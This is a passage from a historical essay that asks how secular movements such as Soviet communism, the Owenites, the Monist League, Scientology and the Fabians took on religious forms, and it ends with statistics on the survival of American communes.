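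Historians disagree about how much God-building influenced the decision to preserve Lenin's body. Krasin had belonged to the God-builders' circle, and Lunacharsky chaired the commission for the permanent mausoleum. Bergman (1990), in *The Image of Jesus in the Russian Revolutionary Movement*, sees the influence of Nikolai Fedorov, a philosopher who expected science to raise the dead, in their roles. Nina Tumarkin, who wrote the standard English history of the cult, also traces the mausoleum to God-building, but the German historian Benno Ennker disputes the connection. Ennker's doubts seem justified. Dzerzhinsky was not a God-builder, the surviving discussions are largely about bacteria and temperature, and men who hoped to resurrect Lenin would hardly have settled for preserving his body for another year. Krasin's beliefs may explain his enthusiasm, but the committee could have made the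 same decision without them.

The leaders decided to turn Lenin's long lying-in-state into a permanent exhibit. They said they were following the wishes of the people, but Schenk reports that the party archives contain only a few letters asking for mummification. Still, the public's grief was real and widespread. Thousands of people asked for more time to see the body, and many sent in tributes. One proposed renaming the months because Lenin was "savior of the world more than Jesus". The committee spent much of its time rejecting such ideas, including an electrified mausoleum with lightning bolts.

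### Red weddings and wedding palaces

In 1923 Trotsky argued that the party also needed rites. According to *The Religious Front*, a history of atheism under Lenin and Stalin, he thought that most Russian workers had icons because the walls would look bare without them, and went to church for the singing and the incense. Because reasoning had not led them to these habits, he thought arguments against God would have little effect. He also expected people to go on wanting to celebrate marriages and mourn deaths, and to return to the priest if the party offered them nothing.

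Young activists were already holding Red Weddings and "Octoberings", where parents gave a baby a name such as Revoliutsia or Vladlen (from Vladimir Lenin) instead of baptising it. These ceremonies soon lost their early popularity. According to Binns's *Soviet Secular Ritual*, most party members distrusted the ceremonies, which reminded them of the God-builders, and long propaganda speeches made them dull. After Trotsky's fall, his support for the idea discredited it, and officials hardly discussed it again until the late 1950s. There are no good figures for how many people took part in the 1920s.

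The revival began in the Baltic republics, where the Lutheran and Catholic churches had become a focus of national feeling. In Estonia, the number of young people confirmed in the Lutheran Church rose from 3,500 in 1950 to more than 10,000 in 1957. That year officials introduced a secular coming-of-age ceremony with a course of instruction beforehand, much like confirmation. By 1976 about 10,000 young Estonians attended the secular ceremony and 566 were confirmed. The first Palace of Weddings opened in Leningrad in November 1959, in a former mansion on the Neva. In 1964 the party adopted secular ritual as national policy.

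By 1977 about three-quarters of couples in Ukraine married with the new ceremony, and 52 per cent of newborn babies had a secular name-giving. Ukraine was the model republic, so these proportions were probably above average. Over the same years, religious ceremonies declined:

| Religious ceremony | Soviet Union, 1961 | Soviet Union, 1972 | Estonia, 1958 | Estonia, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christenings, as a share of births | 40% | 20% | about 50% | 9.4% |
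| Weddings, as a share of marriages | 3% | under 0.5% | 28% | 2.5% |
| Funerals, as a share of deaths | 60% | about 32% | 66% | 34% |

Binns, who took the figures from Soviet publications, warns against crediting the new rites with all of this. Soviet authors tended to publish numbers only when they were impressive, and villages without christenings were often those where the authorities had closed the church. Couples had to register their marriages anyway, and officials were converting the registry offices into ceremonial halls, so couples soon took part without having to choose to. Some people had both a Soviet and a religious ceremony, including as many as a quarter of couples in Lithuania. Church weddings were already rare across the Soviet Union before the wedding palaces opened, so the palaces cannot have caused that decline.

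The origins of the Leningrad palace are another reason not to treat it as a temple. The local Communist youth league suggested it mainly because of divorce, drinking and delinquency among the young. Couples liked it because an official treated them with respect in a beautiful room, instead of taking their money in a dingy office. In Kiev, the groom lit a torch from a flame brought from the war cemetery, and Binns found that the memory of the Second World War moved people far more than the symbols of the revolution. Hardly anyone he met still believed deeply in communism. The Soviet Union thus had its most elaborate rites when its doctrine had the fewest sincere believers, so historians cannot measure faith by the number of ceremonies.

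### How the party enforced its doctrine

Soviet law allowed citizens to believe in God, but the party did not allow its members to. Yemelyan Yaroslavsky, its leading writer on religion, explained in 1919 that the constitution bound the state, whereas the party was a voluntary body that could demand atheism. The ban caused trouble in members' homes. One peasant's wife gouged the eyes out of his portraits of party leaders, and he smashed her icon. Yaroslavsky advised patience, partly because the party had eight men for every woman and could not expect all the men to marry Communists. A member might be reprimanded for baptising a child but could lose his membership or even his life for joining an opposition faction, according to an essay in The Immanent Frame, an online forum on religion.

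Until about 1930, Soviet Marxists could argue in public about philosophy. One school, the "mechanists", thought the natural sciences needed no philosophical supervision. Abram Deborin and his pupils replied that scientists had to apply the laws of dialectics, such as the rule that gradual changes in quantity eventually produce a sudden change in quality. Deborin's side won a formal victory at a conference in April 1929. Younger philosophers then accused him of separating theory from the party's practical tasks. In December 1930 Stalin met the party committee at the institute where many of these critics worked and called Deborin's position "Menshevising idealism", after the Mensheviks, the Bolsheviks' old rivals. On 25 January 1931 the Central Committee condemned Deborin's group in a decree on their journal, *Under the Banner of Marxism*.

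After the decree, a philosopher could no longer win a dispute by showing that he had read Marx more carefully. Deborin recanted and lived until 1963, but the police shot two of his best-known allies, Nikolai Karev and Jan Sten, in the purges of the 1930s.

The party next needed a single text to teach from. The *Short Course* on its history appeared in *Pravda* in September 1938, and the state printed more than 40 million copies before Stalin died in 1953. It presented the party's history as a series of struggles in which Lenin and Stalin were right and their opponents were traitors, among them Bukharin, whom the state had executed that March. Stalin wrote the section on philosophy and edited the rest closely. The Stalin Era, citing David Brandenberger's study of the drafts, reports that he cut dozens of paragraphs about himself and made Lenin and the party's central institutions the main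 actors. The flattery may have embarrassed him, but he also gained from the cuts because he was now the authorized interpreter of both. After Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, the party withdrew the book and published a new history. Few churches replace a scripture that way, but the party's leadership kept the right to decide what the text should be.

### Lysenko and the geneticists

Ten years after Stalin held up biology as a model of precision, the party ruled on heredity. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had dominated Soviet agricultural science since the late 1930s, taught that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings, and rejected the concept of the gene. He promised quick improvements in harvests, which geneticists could not promise. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist and Lysenko's chief opponent, had died in prison in 1943.

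Geneticists nearly defeated Lysenko in early 1948, according to the historian Alexei Kojevnikov in *President of Stalin's Academy*. The party had invited scholars to hold "creative disputes" and criticize one another, and Lysenko's opponents used the invitation to organize meetings against him. In April they won the support of Yuri Zhdanov, the party official responsible for science. Lysenko could not complain about criticism from below because the party had encouraged it, so he wrote to Stalin about Zhdanov instead, and Stalin took Lysenko's side.

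Lysenko then secretly prepared a session of the Agricultural Academy, which he headed, so most of his critics were absent when it met at the end of July. He modelled the session on a party congress, where members could argue until the vote but had to stop afterwards. On the last day he announced that the Central Committee had approved his report, and several geneticists immediately recanted. Stalin had edited the report himself. He wrote "Ha-ha-ha" in the margin next to Lysenko's claim that all science has a class character, and asked about mathematics. He evidently wanted Lysenko's biology to count as true for everyone, not just for workers.

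Within weeks the Ministry of Higher Education was dismissing geneticists and withdrawing their textbooks. Estimates of how many biologists lost their posts run to about 3,000, although nobody has a full list. The Academy of Sciences closed Nikolai Dubinin's laboratory, and he spent several years studying birds. The party expelled Iosif Rapoport, a decorated war veteran who had discovered that chemicals can cause mutations, for refusing to renounce the chromosome theory. None of the four movements offers a clearer example of expulsion over doctrine. Universities did not teach genetics freely again until Khrushchev fell in 1964.

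The physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's younger brother, was then president of the Academy of Sciences and had to preside over the August 1948 meeting where its leaders confessed to having been neutral between the two schools of biology. Kojevnikov likens these rituals of self-criticism to Christian penance, since the accused was not allowed to defend himself. He also warns against seeing a consistent doctrine behind the campaigns. In 1950 Stalin intervened in linguistics to back conventional comparative methods against Nikolai Marr's home-grown, anti-Western theory, the reverse of the outcome in biology. Kojevnikov thinks the party set the rules of the contest and scholars used them to pursue disputes they already had with one another.

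### The physicists' meeting that never took place

Physicists at Moscow University, who resented the better-placed physicists of the Academy of Sciences, saw their chance after Lysenko's victory. They and the academy prepared a conference for 600 people, which was due to open on 21 March 1949 but never took place. An organizing committee met 41 times and approved most of the speeches in advance. Its draft resolution accused Lev Landau and Abram Joffe of servility to the West and Yakov Frenkel of spreading the idealist side of physical theories. The campaign had an antisemitic element, since many of the main targets were Jewish.

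Physicists have long told a story about why the conference was called off. In a version that the physicist Ludwik Kowalski posted to a mailing list, Lavrenty Beria, who supervised the atomic bomb project, suggested purging quantum mechanics and relativity. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, replied that the bomb depended on both theories. Beria told Stalin, and the conference was called off. Kowalski was quoting a Russian academician, who had heard the story from Kurchatov's deputy. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) supports a broader version, connecting physicists' long defence of modern theory with the history of Soviet nuclear weapons.

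Kojevnikov found no document to support the story. He thinks Kurchatov could not have used such an argument, because nobody could admit that the officially correct philosophy might harm physics, and because Kurchatov lacked the standing to make it before the first successful bomb test in August 1949. The records show that on 2 April the minister proposed a new date in May. A party official, Dmitry Shepilov, advised postponing the conference without setting a date, and on 9 April the party's Secretariat agreed. Sergei Vavilov, who by then seems to have wanted the conference stopped, was apparently present at that meeting on other business.

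This account explains why nobody set a new date, but not why the original date in March passed without a conference. Someone may have spoken to Beria in those weeks without leaving a record, so the story is plausible but unproven. Kojevnikov also notes that the critics on the committee spared people in the bomb project, although Landau was in fact doing calculations for it. The bomb may therefore have protected individuals even if it did not save the theories.

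The conference probably would not have done to physics what Lysenko did to biology in any case. The draft resolution did not ban any theory, and the critics had no alternative to the physics they attacked. Sergei Vavilov had also made sure that the academy took part in the preparations, whereas Lysenko had shut it out. Pechenkin concludes that the ideological campaigns in physics and chemistry encouraged conformism and narrowed research but did not destroy much of it.

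### Was it a religion?

The historian Yuri Slezkine argues that it does not matter whether Bolshevism was a religion. In *The House of Government* (2017), a long study of the officials who lived in one Moscow apartment block, he describes the Bolsheviks as a millenarian sect, a group that expects the old world to end violently and a just one to follow within its members' lifetimes. In his account, they were the first apocalyptic sect to take over an existing empire of unbelievers. The first generation of Bolsheviks believed their own prophecy, as their letters and diaries show, and an essay in The Immanent Frame credits Slezkine with settling the question.

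However, Slezkine applies the description very widely. He includes anarchists, followers of Tolstoy and even Symbolist poets among the Russians who thought the world was sick and would not last, and he holds that every state has something sacred at its foundation. Used this broadly, the word "sect" does little to distinguish the Bolsheviks from their contemporaries. In his account, the Bolsheviks still stood out for how soon they expected the new world and for their refusal to compromise while they waited.

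Van Ree (2016), in *Stalinist ritual and belief system*, argues that Stalinists held their leaders sacred but not divine, and supports this by comparing Stalinism with Russian Orthodoxy. Orthodox believers take part in rites to commune with God, while Soviet citizens carrying Stalin's portrait were declaring their loyalty. Stalinist ideology also mixed faith with appeals to evidence.

Both sides quote Stalin. In 1935, according to a relative's diary, he said in private that the people needed a tsar, someone to worship and live for. In 1946 he told his biographers that Marxism "is the religion of a class" and that for the people it was a creed. Van Ree takes this to mean that Stalin thought the masses needed a religion but did not share it. VoegelinView replies that an ideology can work as a religion whatever its leader privately thinks, and that Theravada Buddhists have a religion without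 a creator god. The reply is fair, but it shifts the question from what Stalinists believed to how their beliefs functioned. Van Ree's objection is strong against calling Stalinism a religion in the substantive sense, but weaker against calling it quasi-religious, since that term already implies that there is no god.

Schenk finds similar differences in the Lenin cult. Orthodox tradition regards a saint's undecayed body as a miracle, whereas the party advertised Lenin's as an achievement of Soviet science. The anthropologist Yurchak makes the same contrast in *Form versus Matter*, and the embalmers' methods support it, since they maintain Lenin's appearance by repeatedly treating and replacing his tissue. Parents who named a son Vladlen did not expect Lenin to protect him. Schenk adds that people visited the mausoleum out of duty and curiosity, not for spiritual reasons. That is harder to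 know, because nobody surveyed the visitors, and whoever compared Lenin favourably with Jesus may well have been among them. Schenk himself finds that many ordinary Russians honoured Lenin and St Sergius of Radonezh at the same time, which suggests that they did not distinguish the Lenin cult from religion in the way the party did.

### What state power explains

Much of the Soviet record can be explained without reference to religion. New rulers who have neither won an election nor inherited power can use a founder's body to legitimize their rule. Turkey built a vast mausoleum for Kemal Atatürk and passed a law in 1951 against insulting his memory, without claiming that he had discovered the laws of history. A government can make almost any ceremony popular if it controls the registry offices, and can get people to recite almost any doctrine if it controls their jobs. Many of the scientists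 who denounced colleagues wanted those colleagues' posts.

The German case also suggests that claiming to know the laws of history does not by itself lead a party to punish dissent. The German Social Democrats of the 1890s believed in scientific socialism too. When Eduard Bernstein, one of their leading writers, argued that Marx's predictions were failing, the party voted against his views but did not expel him, and he later represented it in parliament.

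But Lenin's allies expelled Bogdanov in 1909, years before they held state power. Their intolerance probably owed much to Lenin's idea of a disciplined party of professional revolutionaries, which the Germans did not share. State power also doesn't explain why the first Bolsheviks risked prison and exile for a prophecy, or why a government that needed grain thought it had to settle the theory of heredity. The tsars had censored books for centuries without ruling on that theory. Stalin's government did so because it claimed that its authority rested on science, so a science that contradicted the official philosophy was a political problem.

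The end of state support shows most clearly how much depended on the state. The Orthodox Church lost its privileges in 1918 and most of its working churches over the next twenty years, yet 57 per cent of people in the 1937 census still said they were believers, at some risk to themselves. The Communist Party had about 19 million members in the late 1980s, but very few defended it when Boris Yeltsin suspended it in August 1991. Couples in St Petersburg, however, still marry in the palace on the Neva.

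## Comparing movements: which causes fit the record

Comte had wanted a spiritual power since the 1820s, the Technocrats lost several of their leading experts within two weeks of one bad speech, and the Soviet party could imprison people who disagreed with it. Each of these facts seems to explain one movement, so the obvious next step is to try it on the others. Historians, critics and former members have proposed eight causes altogether. If a cause mattered, a particular pattern should appear in the record:

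- A founder's personality: religious forms should appear under commanding leaders, whatever they teach, and not under committees.
- A doctrine that already calls for a spiritual authority: the demand should appear in print before anyone performs a rite, and followers who reject that part of the doctrine should stay secular.
- The need to hold members together: rites should appear when members are scattered or losing interest, and a small circle of friends should manage without them.
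- Loss of the expert audience: the change should come soon after qualified people leave or turn hostile.
- Persecution or ridicule: the change should follow attacks, and the movements that suffer most should change most.
- A religious culture that supplies ready forms: the rites should resemble those of the local churches.
- Legal or financial advantage: the movement should start calling itself a religion when the law favours religions, and its name should change more than its practice.
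- State power: rites should spread as far as officials can enforce them, and shrink when enforcement stops.

The four main movements all became at least slightly religious, so they can't show what happens when a movement doesn't. Four more movements, including one that stayed secular, help with the comparison.

### Robert Owen's Rational Religionists

Robert Owen took over the cotton mills at New Lanark, in Scotland, in 1800 and became known for treating his workers humanely while making a profit. He taught that circumstances form people's characters, so a rationally organized society would produce better people. In *Letters from London* (1843), Engels quotes him blaming marriage, religion and property for every calamity since the world began. In 1835 Owen founded the Association of All Classes of All Nations. Its lecturers had the title "social missionaries" and, according to Humanists UK,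 travelled widely to spread his ideas.

In 1839 the Owenite association merged with a fund-raising society and became the Universal Community Society of Rational Religionists. Desmond (2024), in *The Atheist Breakaway*, calls the new name a subterfuge. Only churches could legally charge for admission to a Sunday lecture, and the Manchester clergy had taken the gatekeepers of the Owenites' hall to court for charging. Owen therefore registered the halls as places of worship for a Protestant sect. The Bishop's Court then required the lecturers to swear that they were Christians and believed the Scriptures to be the revealed word of God. Lecturers in Manchester and Bristol who had been preaching the opposite took the oath to keep their halls open.

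Legal advantage explains the name and the oath, but the hymns are probably older. The Dictionary of Hymnology's *Owenite rational and social hymns* describes a hymn book for the Association of All Classes of All Nations, a name the movement gave up in 1839. Engels heard such hymns in a Manchester hall that held about 3,000 people and filled up every Sunday. The audience stood while a choir and orchestra performed communist words to religious or half-religious tunes. Then a lecturer walked on wearing his hat and made the audience laugh, often at the expense of the clergy. Engels thought the meetings partly resembled church gatherings in form, but he also wrote that English socialists wanted nothing to do with religion.

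At its peak in the early 1840s, the movement had 62 branches and drew 50,000 people a week to its Sunday lectures. In October 1839, loyal Owenites had taken over an estate in the south of England and restarted the calendar to mark the beginning of a new moral world. The community there lasted about five years, according to *Peace and Harmony*, another chapter by Desmond, and its collapse brought down the movement's Central Board.

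Charles Southwell, one of the most popular Owenite lecturers, resigned in September 1841. He complained that socialism had been "churched" and its preachers "reverended", and that members practised "idolatry" towards Owen, whom they called "our dear father". He also objected that the leadership had stopped impromptu questions after lectures. The movement's newspaper refused to print his letter of resignation. Owenism therefore had rites and some control over opinion, but Southwell left of his own accord. The evidence that members held Owen sacred also comes partly from Southwell, who had fallen out with Owen.

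### The German Monist League

Monism is the view that mind and matter are one substance governed by one set of laws. The German biologist Ernst Haeckel based his version on Darwin's theory of evolution and called it "a monistic religion" as early as 1868 (Weir 2012, *The Riddles of Monism*). He published an 1892 lecture as *Monism as Connecting Religion and Science*. The German Monist League, founded in 1906, attracted about 5,500 members, mainly doctors, secondary-school teachers, writers and engineers.

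Wilhelm Ostwald, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, became chairman of the League in 1911 and began issuing what he called Monistic Sunday Sermons. The library catalogue entry for the *Monistische Sonntagspredigten* lists 101 numbers by 1914 and another 38 by 1916. His ethics had one main rule, "waste no energy, utilize it", which he applied to industrial standards and an international language, among other things. His critic Dennert reported in *Der Hamburger Monistenkongreß* that Ostwald also claimed science was taking over the highest questions from religion. From 1911 the League was the main sponsor of a three-year campaign to persuade Germans to leave the state churches.

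The League, however, had no binding doctrine. Haeckel thought evolution unified the sciences, Ostwald thought energy did, and Ostwald's successor, Franz Müller-Lyer, proposed sociology. Haeckel, the founder, and Ostwald, the chairman, had both become nationalists, and they resigned when most members opposed the First World War. Dissenters had to leave Enfantin's church, but League members could outvote the leader whose sermons they read. The League carried on without Haeckel and Ostwald until the Nazis banned it in 1933.

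### Dianetics and Scientology

In May 1950 L. Ron Hubbard, an American science fiction writer, published *Dianetics: The Modern Science of Mental Health*. According to the book, a "reactive mind" records every painful experience, and these recordings, called engrams, later cause neuroses and illness. A partner called an auditor has the patient relive the painful moments until the engrams are erased. A person with no engrams left is called a "clear". Kent (1999), in *The Creation of ‘Religious’ Scientology*, finds no sign that Hubbard initially wanted people to see Dianetics as anything but a science. Hubbard promised results "independent of mysticism or metaphysics", though he never produced any research protocols.

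Within months, auditors were reporting engrams from past lives. Kent cites a plausible explanation by the sociologist Roy Wallis. When patients still had symptoms after dealing with what seemed to be their earliest engram, their auditors concluded that there must be an earlier one, and eventually they were looking for engrams from before the patient's life began.

Meanwhile, scientific reviewers attacked Hubbard's book. Joseph Winter, a doctor on his board, had resigned by October 1950, partly because he thought the past lives were fanciful. In January 1951 the New Jersey Board of Medical Examiners accused Hubbard's foundation of teaching medicine without a licence. Hubbard lost control of his organization in Wichita in February 1952, and that December he agreed to repay more than $9,000 he had taken from it.

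On 10 April 1953 Hubbard wrote to an associate, Helen O'Brien, asking what she thought of "the religion angle". He called it "a problem in practical business" and said a religious charter would be necessary in Pennsylvania or New Jersey. In December he incorporated three churches in New Jersey, including the Church of Scientology. The following month, however, he published a statement that Scientology was neither a psychotherapy nor a religion. A course he ran in 1954 cost $800 and could lead to a certificate as a Doctor of Scientology, a Freudian psychoanalyst or a Doctor of Divinity.

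Hubbard denied that he was being opportunistic and claimed a connection with Buddhism and the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures. Kent thinks the charge was very probably true, although he allows that a few passages of the letter can be read differently. The dates support Kent, since Hubbard gave the past lives a religious meaning only after he had lost money and members. But the hope of legal protection can't explain where the past lives came from. Auditors reported them before the medical board acted, and Hubbard lost a doctor and had trouble with a financial backer over them at a time when he needed both.

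The religious label may have lasted longer in Scientology than among the Owenites because Hubbard already had a doctrine of immortal souls that suited a church. Followers in both movements objected to the label. Some Scientologists in Phoenix could not accept that the best way to win was to "BECOME the enemy". The Owenites dropped "Religionists" from their name in 1842. Scientology's doctrine of souls also means that it meets even a substantive definition of religion, so it is more than quasi-religious.

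### The Fabian Society

The Fabian Society began among people who had considered founding something more spiritual. Many had first looked at Comte's religion. In *The History of the Fabian Society*, Pease (1916) recalls that most freethinking young men of the early 1880s read Comte and spent some Sunday mornings at the positivists' chapel in London or went to Frederic Harrison's evening lectures. Few could stand "a made-up theology and a make-believe religion" for long.

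In the autumn of 1883 Thomas Davidson, a Scottish philosopher who had settled in America, spoke to small groups in London about a Fellowship of the New Life. His listeners went on meeting in Pease's rooms after he left. Some wanted a fellowship for "the cultivation of a perfect character in each and all", with manual labour and religious communion. On 4 January 1884 the group voted ten to four for a rival plan. They named the new society after Fabius, a Roman general famous for wearing his enemies down, and committed members to nothing more definite than an earlier resolution against the competitive system.

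The Fabian Society, in an article for its 130th anniversary, presents this as a split between spiritual and economic aims. Pease, who was there, thought it was scarcely a split, because everyone present joined the Fabians. The supporters of the other plan also formed their Fellowship of the New Life. It ran a kindergarten, a small press and a shared house in Bloomsbury, where the residents quarrelled despite their high ideals. Later there was an Ethical Church in Croydon. The Fellowship had 115 members in 1896 and dissolved two years later.

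The Fabian Society's *Report on Fabian Policy*, presented to an international socialist congress in 1896, states that the society had no distinctive opinions on religion, marriage, art or "historic Evolution". The society insisted on being as critical of Marx as Marx had been of Saint-Simon and Owen. Its tracts used official statistics because socialists' own guesses had usually made conditions look better than they were. It urged members to join other organizations, and asked socialists who looked forward to "a sensational historical crisis" to join some other society. The society's account of itself is no doubt flattering, but the 1884 decision to keep members' commitments vague supports it.

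### Testing the causes

In the table, "yes" means the cause was present before the movement took on religious forms, and "late" means it appeared only afterwards. "Partly" means the cause was weak or came before only some of the religious forms. The entries for the Fabians describe their early years.

| Cause | Saint-Simonians | Comte | Technocracy Inc. | Soviet Union | Owenites | Monist League | Scientology | Fabians |
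|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanding founder or leader | Late | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Doctrine calling for a spiritual authority | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Members hard to hold together | Late | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Loss of the expert audience | Late | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Persecution or ridicule | Late | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Late | Yes | No |
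| Churches to copy from | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal or financial advantage | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| State power | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| How religious it became | Strongly | Strongly | Weakly | Strongly | Partly | Weakly | Strongly | Not at all |

A cause isn't necessary if even one movement became religious without it, and it isn't sufficient if even one movement had it and stayed secular. A cause that is neither necessary nor sufficient can still matter. For example, smoking causes lung cancer, even though some people who have never smoked get it and most smokers don't.

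Persecution and ridicule were neither necessary nor sufficient to make a movement religious. The Saint-Simonians had Supreme Fathers and a hierarchy by the end of 1829, before the prosecutions and the cartoons. Comte lost his academic posts, but persecution didn't drive him to found a religion. The table can't show whether persecution is sufficient, because its only secular movement, the Fabians, wasn't persecuted, but Southwell's case shows that it isn't. After leaving the Owenites, he started an atheist paper, *The Oracle of Reason*, and was jailed for a year for blasphemy. He came out as hostile to religion as before and was soon arrested again for interrupting the consecration of a chapel. Owen had reacted to prosecution by registering his halls as churches, so the effect of persecution evidently depends on what the people under attack already want.

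A doctrine that calls for a spiritual authority fits the record better. It isn't a necessary cause, because Hubbard founded a church without such a doctrine, and the Owenites had hymns and missionaries without one. But no movement in the table taught such a doctrine and stayed secular. The Saint-Simonian journal came closest, but its contributors began to turn to religion after only about a year. The timing also fits, since both the Saint-Simonians and Comte demanded a spiritual authority years before they had any rites.

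This result is less impressive than it looks, because an office that rules on belief is one of the four signs of a quasi-religious institution, and people who call for such an office are likely to create one. The doctrine explains much less about why they also wanted costumes, festivals and a sacred founder.

The Fellowship of the New Life and the Fabian Society allow a closer comparison because they came out of the same meetings. J. F. Oakeshott, the Fellowship's most persistent organizer, also sat on the Fabian executive for many years. The members' personalities therefore can't explain much of the difference between the two groups. The Fellowship aimed to perfect its members' characters, which gave it a reason to concern itself with how they lived, and it eventually had a church. The Fabians wanted to change laws, which had little to do with members' private lives.

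Of the possible causes, having a commanding leader comes closest to distinguishing the other movements from the Fabians. But the Saint-Simonians adopted their religion after Saint-Simon had died and before Enfantin ruled alone. A domineering founder may make a church more likely, but his personality stays much the same while his movement changes, so something else has to explain when the church appears. Hubbard promoted Dianetics as a science for more than three years before he founded a church, and Owen was running cotton mills decades before his followers sang hymns.

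Movements can take on religious forms without losing their experts, since the Monists had a Nobel laureate writing their sermons. They don't need state power either, because only the Soviet party had it. All eight movements operated in societies with churches, so the surrounding religion cannot explain why seven took on religious forms and one did not. It does help explain which forms they chose, such as sacraments in Catholic France and hymns and travelling preachers in Protestant England. Several leaders had a motive to introduce rites because their members were hard to hold together, but testing whether rites keep people loyal would take experiments.

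Some branches of the main movements were secular, and they make good comparisons because they shared so much with the religious ones. All of them did work that outsiders could judge. The Saint-Simonians who became bankers had to satisfy shareholders, Littré had a scholarly reputation apart from Comte, members of the Continental Committee found work on a federal survey, Soviet physicists had to run experiments and build a bomb, and the Fabians used figures that anyone could look up. Exposure to outside judgment is not among the eight causes, but it may be as important as most of them.

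The idea that outside work keeps a movement secular has two problems. People who already disliked a movement's religious side may have been the ones who looked for other work, in which case the work did not make them secular. Outside work also did not restrain the Monist League, which was full of doctors and engineers whose jobs tested their competence every day. Those jobs did not test whether mind and matter are one substance, so outside work probably restrains a movement only when it tests the movement's own claims.

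### How far the comparison can go

Eight causes, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, but the table has only eight movements, so it lacks most of the combinations that would separate the effect of one cause from another's. By the end of 1953, for example, Hubbard had six of the eight causes, and nobody can say whether he would have founded a church with only three. The Fabians had only the one cause that all the movements shared, so their column cannot show which of the other seven would have made a difference.

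Many entries are also judgements made in hindsight. "Partly" is a convenient answer when a movement does not fit. Dating Comte's religion from the 1820s instead of 1849 would change his entry for losing the experts from "yes" to "late", because he repeatedly failed to get an academic chair between those dates.

Religious labels can be unreliable evidence because opponents often supplied them. Southwell wanted to embarrass the Owenites when he called their lecturers "reverended", and Dennert disliked the Monists. But a movement's own labels can be just as unreliable. When Lord Brougham presented the Owenites' petition for an inquiry into their system in January 1840, Hansard recorded them as the Society of Rational Religionists, "vulgarly called Socialists". "Socialists" was the more accurate name, since Owen had adopted "Rational Religionists" to keep his gatekeepers out of court.

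## Statistics and experiments on ritual, sacrifice and group survival

In 1874 the journalist Charles Nordhoff toured America's communes to learn why some lasted. According to Thies's *The Success of American Communes*, he concluded that the members of a harmonious commune must agree on some question "so important as to take the place of religion". If Nordhoff was right, secular reformers had a practical reason to adopt rites, sacrifices and a creed, whatever they thought about God. Communes are good evidence because their membership and closing dates are usually clear. Americans also founded hundreds of them, some of which were religious sects while others followed Robert Owen or the French socialist Charles Fourier.

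### Which communes lasted

Modern research on the subject began with the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter's *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), which describes six processes that tie people to a group. People stay partly because they have given something up (sacrifice) or contributed something they would lose by leaving (investment). They become attached to one another by dropping outside ties (renunciation) and by working, eating and worshipping together (communion). They obey because the group has worn down their old sense of themselves, for example through public confession (mortification), and because they come to accept its authority as right (surrender).

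Kanter compared 30 communes from before the Civil War. Nine lasted at least 25 years, about a generation, and these generally used more of the six processes than the other 21. However, all nine were religious, so her comparison cannot separate the effect of the sacrifices from that of the beliefs.

The anthropologist Jonathan Andelson pointed out another weakness in her method, summarized in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019). She counted a commune as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any time. A commune that lasts fifty years has ten times as long to try celibacy as one that lasts five, so long-lived communes would tend to score higher even if celibacy did not help them last.

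The sociologist John Hall reanalysed her data in 1988 and found that a shared ethnic background was also associated with commitment. Many of the lasting communes consisted of German-speaking immigrants who had crossed the Atlantic together. A member who left would have had to make a living among strangers in a foreign language, and that prospect may have kept people from leaving as effectively as ritual did.

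Larger samples show the same gap between religious and secular communes. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a 1973 study by Stephan and Stephan of 143 communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. Of the religious communes, 63 per cent lasted ten years, compared with 17 per cent of the secular ones.

Researchers usually study such figures with survival analysis, which estimates the risk each year that a commune open at the start of the year will close during it. If 40 communes reach their tenth anniversary and four close before their eleventh, the dissolution rate for that year is 10 per cent. Communes still open when the records stop count among those at risk until that date and then leave the calculation, so researchers don't have to guess how long they lasted.

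Suppose the yearly rate never changes. To leave 17 per cent of communes after ten years, it must be about 16 per cent, because 0.84 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.17. To leave 63 per cent, it must be about 4.5 per cent. Of 100 communes of each kind, the numbers still open would then be:

| Years since founding | Secular (16% close each year) | Religious (4.5% close each year) |
|---|---|---|
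| 1 | 84 | 96 |
| 2 | 71 | 91 |
| 5 | 42 | 79 |
| 10 | 17 | 63 |
| 20 | 3 | 40 |

On these figures, a secular commune was between three and four times as likely as a religious one to close in any given year. The anthropologist Richard Sosis published a survival analysis of 200 nineteenth-century American communes in 2000, with results close to those in the last row. After twenty years, 39 per cent of the religious communes and 6 per cent of the secular ones were still open. The secular figure is higher than a constant closure rate predicts, perhaps because the weakest communes closed early. The two studies probably share many communes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be.

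Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, then asked whether costly requirements explained the gap. They collected the rules of 83 communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, including uniform clothing, limits on contact with outsiders, the surrender of possessions and bans on alcohol. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many of these requirements on average. Religious communes with more requirements also lasted longer, but the number of requirements was unrelated to how long secular communes lasted.

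This is the most important result in the commune literature for movements that wanted a church's discipline without belief in God, because it suggests that sacrifices alone do not hold a group together. But the result is fragile, because most of the secular communes had few requirements and closed within a few years. With so little variation in either, a relationship between them would be hard to detect.

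Thies studied 281 communes founded between 1683 and 1937 and found that those scoring higher on an index of commitment were more likely to succeed. So were those that allowed some private property, which demands less sacrifice. The Harmony Society, a German sect that settled in Pennsylvania in 1805, held its property in common but let members keep household gardens. It also taught that intercourse was wrong even within marriage. The society reached 1,000 members in 1817, then slowly shrank as members aged and died. Its members were loyal and it lasted about a century, but celibacy contributed to its end.

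### Why a useless sacrifice might help

A requirement such as a dress code produces nothing, so it is odd that groups with more of them do better. The economist Laurence Iannaccone offered an explanation in the early 1990s, in work on why strict churches were growing while liberal ones declined. He started from free riding, which means enjoying what a group produces without contributing to it. A congregation sings better when everyone sings, but each person can stay silent and listen to the others. The church can't easily measure enthusiasm, and charging for admission would turn away the people it wants to convert.

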